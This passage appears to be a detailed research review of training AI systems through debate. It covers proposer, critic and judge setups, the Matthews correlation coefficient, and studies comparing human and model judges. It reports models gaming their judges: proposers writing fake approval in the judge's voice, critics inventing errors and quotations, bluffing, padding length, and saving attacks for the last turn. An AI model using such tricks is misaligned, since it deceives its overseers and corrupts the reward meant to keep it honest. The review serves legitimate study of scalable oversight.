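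Proposers stopped following instructions to deceive in much the same way. The DeepMind team prompted some proposers to give a convincing wrong answer. Early in training they followed the prompt, sometimes clumsily. One wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Later they solved the problems normally, and their accuracy peaked at a level similar to ordinary proposers'. The team suggests that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

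When the judge was weaker, though, critics prompted to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge continued to accept these errors as real, and the reward removes dishonesty only when the judge rejects it. The team also calls this a mild test, since a model may drop a prompted behaviour more easily than a learned one.

### Training both roles at once

A solution gets its reward only after the critic and judge have responded, and a critique's value depends on the solution it attacks. To train the roles together, the team uses a method it calls "prefix-then-diverge":

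1. The program picks one turn of the debate at random.
2. The model writes all the earlier turns once, and these stay fixed.
3. It writes several versions of the chosen turn and completes the debate separately from each.
4. The judge votes on every completed debate, and the model learns only from the versions of the chosen turn.

For example, suppose the program picks the critique. The model writes one solution and four critiques. The proposer gets seven, six, six and one of the eight votes after the respective critiques, so the critiques receive rewards of 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.875, an average of 0.375. The team's reinforcement-learning algorithm is proprietary, but a standard one such as GRPO would favour the fourth critique. All four critiques attack the same solution, so the differences in reward come only from the critiques and from noise in the votes.

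With two turns, about half of each batch trains the proposer and the rest trains the critic. A longer variant adds a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critique. The rebuttal receives the same r as the solution, and the judge still decides only whether the original answer was right.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To find out whether the judge is still doing its job, the team compares its verdicts with the answer key. There are four possible outcomes. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge approves, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it approves, and true negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them:

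MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The table shows three invented judges, each assessing 100 solutions of which 70 are correct.

| | Careful judge | Judge fooled by the proposer | Judge fooled by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved (TP) | 63 | 69 | 20 |
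| Correct but rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong but approved (FP) | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 20 | 5 | 28 |
| Share approved | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

For the careful judge, the numerator is 63 × 20 − 10 × 7, or 1,190, and the denominator is the square root of 73 × 70 × 30 × 27, or about 2,034, so the MCC is about 0.585. The other two judges make opposite mistakes, and MCC falls for both. The share approved, which is also the proposer's average reward, rises in one case and falls in the other, so it can't show by itself whether the judge has got worse. MCC also doesn't reward random verdicts as macro-F1 does, because a judge that tosses a coin has an expected MCC of about 0.

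The team defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training. This is a little too broad, because an improving proposer stops making obvious mistakes, and the judge may score worse on the subtle ones that remain without being exploited. Hacking is the better explanation when the proposer's reward also rises while its accuracy falls.

### Peak accuracy

When the proposer trained on the judge's votes alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC kept falling, and the proposer's accuracy on the validation problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

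The table gives the highest accuracy the proposer reached under each kind of reward. This accuracy is for the proposer's first answer only and does not involve the critic.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Verified answers | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Verified rewards beat the judge alone by 0.0467, and the critic adds 0.0211. The share of the gap that debate recovers is therefore

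(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 0.45.

The 45% is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences. The score for verified rewards comes from a single training run. If only that score moved to one end or the other of its 95% interval, the share would be about 34% or 66%, assuming the interval is roughly symmetrical.

The evidence that debate has the higher peak is stronger. The team puts the probability at 99.87%, but concedes that this is overconfident because its calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also did only three training runs with the judge alone and four with the critic.

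### After the peak

The peak figures make the judge working alone look better than it would be in practice, because the team used the answer key to find the best point in training for each peak. A developer without a key would see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall, and so would have no reason to stop at the right moment. That developer would probably miss the peak and gain little from its extra two points, but a method whose accuracy holds steady would be useful even if training stopped late.

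The transcripts show that the judge rewarded proposers for saying their solutions were sound. Without a critic, proposers began to write comments to this effect in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

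In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. Any subset of the first seven letters may remain under it, so the proposer counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. The rest of the solution is mostly self-praise, such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the absent critic) and "Easy win". The judge repeated the argument and approved it.

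The assumption is wrong, as a critic could have explained in one sentence. The secretary may type letter 9 before lunch or receive it only after starting on the afternoon's pile. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every selection of those letters gives 704.

Trained critics did sometimes make objections of this kind. In a problem about minimizing an expression, the proposer found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this limit an equation has only one real solution, while the problem needs three. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another transcript, the critic bluffed against a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and approved the solution. The team chose these examples, so they don't show how often the judge gets such cases right.

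Tricks like the invented applause are also easy to reuse. When the DeepMind team trained on a fifth of the problems, hacking began sooner. The gap between training and validation reward was also much smaller with the model judge than with verified rewards. The team's explanation is that a flaw in the judge can be exploited on nearly any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If the judge is easy to fool on a few problems, the model being trained may therefore learn to fool it on all the others.

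Slower training could explain part of the steadiness. To keep two roles stable, the team cut the learning rate by three quarters in the debate runs and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. At any step, the proposer in a debate has therefore had much less training than the proposer facing the judge alone, and may just take longer to learn the same tricks.

Some evidence counts against this. Slower training wouldn't obviously lead to a higher peak. The team also set proposers and critics from different stages of training against one another. Later proposers beat a given critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off, and critics improved until about 25%. So learning seems to have largely settled well before the end, and accuracy still didn't fall. But the paper doesn't mention the direct test, which would be to train against the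 judge alone at the lower learning rate.

### Critics that win by writing more

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. If the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, every solution gets a reward near zero, and the reward barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

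The team therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a player went over. The proposer's first solution had no limit. Training went similarly at all three lengths, although critics with 150 words used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The team concludes that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

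The drawback is that 150 words are enough for a critic to name an unjustified step, but perhaps not enough to explain a subtle error to a judge that is worse at mathematics. The limit also removes only one way of exploiting the judge. A developer can notice without an answer key that a critic is winning nearly every debate. But if the critic wins half of them by bluffing, the win rate looks normal, and only labelled examples would expose the problem.

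A concurrent experiment with a less favourable balance also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree with the proposer and then attack in its last speech, when the proposer had no turn left to reply.

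The proposer could improve even as its judge got worse because a proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for its solutions. It can therefore learn from a judge that is wrong most of the time. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly everything, but a correct solution still receives ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

The DeepMind team suggests that the task explains part of the difference in results. The model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems and criticise most solutions, and the experimenters had limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's harder problems left the proposer and critic more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models, prompts and limits on the critic, so we can't identify the cause by comparing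 them.

### Rebuttals for a weaker judge

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge faster than it had hacked the normal judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal after the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. Rebuttals had shown no benefit in early runs with the normal judge.

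Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to an untrained critic's opening. The difference may be that trained critics mislead a weak judge. In the two-turn debates, DeepMind's critics routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A proposer that can reply can point out that it never wrote the quoted words.

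In a milder case from one transcript, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations, and the critic urged the judge to "please carefully examine" a derivative without naming any fault in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge approved the solution.

The rebuttals weren't good examples of argument either. Proposers used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge's verdicts improved, but neither debater learned to argue the way the team had hoped.

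### Teaching a critic with true answers

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs, so the team tested whether the model could do better. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key, in two separate ways. One rewarded the critic for correctly deciding whether a solution was right. The other rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which meant defending right answers as well as attacking wrong ones.

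The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well. It could also learn to convince the judge of the truth, but only slowly. The team suggests that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict. A critic that knows the right answer can therefore still struggle to persuade the judge. ACC-Collab also trains its critic on true answers, but that critic advises an actor that trains alongside it, whereas the frozen judge here never learns to use the critic's help.

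Under the rules of the debate, the judge must decide whether the final answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound. A critic that finds a bad step hasn't proved the answer wrong, because the proposer may have reached the right number by luck. The judge may then have to work out the answer itself, which the debate was meant to make unnecessary.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

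Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training to test which parts of a debate make it effective. It selected among many samples instead of changing the models' weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to over 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker judge then read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

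Choosing the best of n random samples imitates training, with a larger n for stronger training. If N solutions stand in order from the lowest score to the highest, and the n draws may repeat, the chance of choosing the one in place i is

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random pick. The critic's choice works the same way, but favours critiques that lower the judge's score. The proposer's choice then uses the scores after those critiques.

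Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems, a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic countered the hacking on programming and Lean. Rebuttals helped further on programming and the puzzles but made results worse on Lean. A lone proposer given as many tokens as the longest debate did worse than the debates on programming and the puzzles, but better on Lean.

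Selecting the strongest critiques, however, made almost no overall difference to the proposer's accuracy. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge gives a right and a wrong solution these scores:

| What the judge reads | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The solution and an average critique | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The solution and the strongest critique | 0.45 | 0.10 |

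Without a critic, the judge scores the wrong solution above the correct one. An average critique is enough to reverse this, and a stronger one widens the gap. In a follow-up comment on the results, a researcher found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a good deal, but selecting the harshest ones mostly didn't help.

Stronger critiques did help on half of the ten programming problems, where they were better at finding an input that breaks the program. In one problem, the program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula. For a star with two arms of length one, a weak critique gave the answer as 6, which matched the formula. A strong critique gave it as 4 and rejected the formula. The judge put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.59 after the weak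 critique and 0 after the strong one.

The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge could output only a single word, so it could not write out a check.

In DeepMind's early experiments, by contrast, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and the team concludes that the critic must train along with the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing among 50 solutions can't produce a behaviour that none of them contains, or carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training may favour tricks that work on every question, and DeepMind's proposers learned one when they began to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic might cope with a fixed pool of solutions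 but fail against a proposer that has thousands of training steps to learn how to beat it.

The question remains open because DeepMind mentions its fixed critics only briefly, and Arcadia Alignment's confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques. A fair test would compare training the proposer against a fixed critic with training it against a learning critic, using the same training length and word limits, and would keep measuring accuracy well after it peaks.

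### Evolving prompts to persuade

Changing only the debaters' prompts can also improve them. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateQD, which starts with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these prompts argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge can't see. In each generation, the program drops the worse half of nearly every family, and a language model writes variations on the rest.

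Reedi and colleagues ran this contest with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt's Elo rating rises when its debater wins, whether or not the answer is right. Under the truth goal, two prompts work as a team, and their rating rises when the judge picks the right answer, with more credit for hard questions. The debates are otherwise the same.

After 20 generations, the persuasion prompts did at least as well as the truth prompts on new questions. Their accuracy also fell less from the training questions to the new ones, by up to 13.94%. Reedi and colleagues argue that a debater that must convince a sceptic has to produce reasons, and that reasons carry over to new questions better than memorised answers. However, some of their training sets had only three, five or ten questions, which makes memorising unusually easy.

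A smaller gap between training and validation doesn't necessarily mean better answers. DeepMind also found that the gap was larger with verified rewards than with a model judge, yet verified rewards still produced the most accurate proposer on the validation problems.

In one of the DebateQD experiments, a prompt's Elo rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892). The correlation covers all seven prompt families, including one of deliberately inept prompts, which would raise it even if the ratings predicted little about accuracy among the better prompts. In another experiment, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations. In each of these debates, one debater defends the true answer, which gives the judge some protection against a deceptive opponent. On the car ban, neither side starts with the advantage of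 a true answer, and rewarding only wins would not in itself favor the rational prompts over the deceptive ones.

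## Human judges and weaker model judges compared

Google DeepMind trained its proposer and critic with a language model as judge, although Irving and colleagues originally gave that role to a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models use the same kind of debate equally well. They analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

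### Recording a belief before the debate

The claims are about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and 3D bioprinting. For each development, Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false general statement, plus a true and a false statement on each of ten narrower subjects.

For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that people have built aircraft that can reach the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has done this reliably. One narrower subject is American policy in the 1970s, where the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it supported research into them and then decided they weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably prefer the false account.

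Claude Opus 4.5 argues both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters write each round at the same time because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, found a bias towards the second speaker when debaters took turns.

Before reading anything, each person chose between the two general statements. This split the judges into two roughly equal groups, one with a correct prior belief and one with a mistaken one. They then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate, they answered the specific question again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their answers.

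If 58% of judges are right after a debate, they may have learned from it or already known the answer. Comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate controls for what the judge already knew. The balance between judges who start out right and those who start out wrong matters because a debate can't raise the first group's accuracy or lower the second's. With both groups, researchers can count how many judges a debate corrects and how many it misleads.

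The sorting depends on the quality of the statements, which no outside expert checked. For example, the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs is marked true. A doctor thinking of working hearts and kidneys might reasonably reject it and be sorted into the mistaken group.

### How people changed their minds

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

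| Format | Prior belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was nine points ahead, a gap that chance alone would produce about a quarter of the time.

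Debate's advantage over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned right answers. Of those who started out right, only 4 of 38 gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. This makes sense because half of the consultants argued for a falsehood and nobody contradicted them. Debate was no better at fixing mistakes. It corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong, while consultancy corrected 16 of 39. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

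Starting below 50% also makes the debate's gain look larger. People who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41.3% to 50%, and coin tosses would match or beat the final 57.6% about 9% of the time. However, the debates evidently did more than unsettle people, because these judges gave up only about a tenth of their right answers, compared with the half they would have given up by tossing a coin.

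An earlier experiment found much the same. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it. The difference between the formats was clear for people with mainstream views but not for the sceptics.

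Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a judge might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Human judges were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit does carry over, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing.

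These debates may also have been easier to judge than those a developer would worry about most. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models persuade better when they defend what they already believe. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the facts, so the debater defending the false statement may have been less persuasive than a model that believed it. Style can matter as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 participants by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026), rhetorical style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

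### Models that already knew most of the answers

Without instructions about what to believe, the larger models initially answered 85% to 93% of questions correctly. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
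| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044), though Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses the threshold (p = .068). GPT-5.2's result may be weaker than it looks because each debate appears twice, once with the speeches in each order, so its 15 changed verdicts could come from as few as eight claims.

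Claude Sonnet 4 and the human judges switched from right answers to wrong ones at almost the same rate, about one in ten, but the model started with far more right answers. If people had started at 85.26% and changed their answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81.5%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41.3% and kept its own rates, its accuracy would have risen to about 47.5%. In both calculations, the starting point explains more than half of the difference in how their accuracy changed.

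The other four models compare even better with people. All four gave up a smaller share of their right answers, and three corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. These figures therefore give little support to the paper's title, which contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't. The comparison is rough, because some of the counts are tiny and the few questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than those the public gets wrong.

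Small open models did worse. After a debate, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, though only Gemma's drop is statistically significant. Much of the problem was position bias, with judges like these responding more to the order of the speeches than to their content. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's speeches came first and 27.3% when they came second. Llama was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time, respectively.

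Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak to follow them. This would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps mainly when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people differ from models in more than ability, so this experiment can't test the idea.

### Whether a model can borrow a mistaken belief

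Carro and colleagues wanted to give the models more mistakes to correct, so they added a general belief to the judge's instructions that was true for half of the judgments and false for the rest. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | True belief | False belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
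| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% | 50.3% to 60.1% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, so debate can help a model judge that starts closer to people's level. But no model with a false belief came close to the 44.4% that people with a mistaken prior reached. Debate even strengthened the false belief in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2.

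The instructions may be the reason. They require the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective" and not to rely on general knowledge, but also allow it to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A model judge that stays wrong may be following its instructions, while the human judges could use whatever they knew. The researchers acknowledge that models may interpret these instructions as contradictory.

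The beliefs assigned to models were also stronger than people's own beliefs. Models' first answers matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their own 67% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief reported an average confidence of 83 before the debate, compared with 61 for people with a false belief. The prompt produced a judge with a firm opinion, although the topics were meant to be ones on which people hold weak opinions.

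Some evidence also suggests that a prompt changes what a model says more than what it treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Prompted models played their characters convincingly, but their internal representation of truth changed little. A judge told to believe that controlled fusion has never worked may likewise say so without treating it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probes may track something other than belief, and they didn't test any of the judges in the debate experiment.

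Training might produce a more realistic mistake than prompting. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), false facts given in a prompt held up less well under push-back than false facts that models learned from thousands of invented documents. A judge trained this way would not need an instruction to stay in character.

Even then, it might not revise its views as a person does. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recorded the opinions of 391 people before and after they read three online comments, then asked six models to predict each person's second opinion. When the models knew the person's first opinion, five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction, but all six predicted more frequent and smaller changes of opinion than people actually made. The models failed when they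 had to infer the first opinion from the person's background and personality.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with personas that combined participants' backgrounds with their beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, model judges with these personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those without them and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how far the assigned belief overrides what the model knows. If so, the results reflect the prompt as much as debate. A fairer comparison would skip the prompt and give each model enough questions it gets wrong unaided that it starts near 41%.

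### Voting and discussion after a debate

Human judges were most accurate when their verdicts were combined in simulated votes. Carro and colleagues collected individual verdicts, then sorted them into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting added two correct groups at each stage, so the gain from the debate was 14 groups with either method.

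Voting also exaggerates any change in individual accuracy that crosses 50%. If three independent judges each improve from 41.3% to 57.6%, the accuracy of their majority rises from 37% to 61%, and the extra gain comes only from combining their votes. The more useful figure is the majority's advantage over a single judge after the debate, which is about four points.

Discussing a debate with other people didn't make human judges more accurate. In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people deliberated with two language models instead, accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% with the debate and to 57.1% after the deliberation, and neither change was significant.

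The model panels had three or seven judges. Some judges were given a true belief in their instructions and others a false one, and the majority was always larger by one judge. Half of the panels had a mistaken majority, so the accuracy of voting would be near 50% unless the debate changed the judges' minds. The table shows accuracy for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
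|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Discussion, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

No method made the judges significantly more accurate than they were before the debate. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three, as one would expect when jurors tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring the judges to agree made their verdicts significantly less accurate, but the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree were counted as wrong, which could account for much of the drop.

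Weighting the model judges' verdicts by confidence is risky because the models were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not that belief was true. A model with a false belief was therefore least confident when it was right. Among human judges, more confident verdicts were more often right. About 61% of all their verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

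Judges who switched sides after discussion mostly joined the majority. In panels of three that were free to disagree, 25.1% of judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Correct minorities also gave way more often than mistaken ones in these uniform panels (25.8% versus 17.7% with three judges, and 16.5% versus 8.6% with seven). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference in panels of three is not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the judges with false beliefs may just have followed their instructions more rigidly.

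The pattern reversed when the panels mixed five different models and gave them varied personas. With seven judges, mistaken minorities yielded to the majority 27.8% of the time and correct ones 11.1%. These panels' accuracy had apparently fallen from 61.3% to 58.3% during the debate, but discussion then raised it to 64.3%, a significant gain. Since the models and the personas changed together, it is unclear from this experiment which was responsible. Repeating it with mixed models and no personas would help separate their effects, and taking a vote before the discussion would show whether the discussion improved on that vote.
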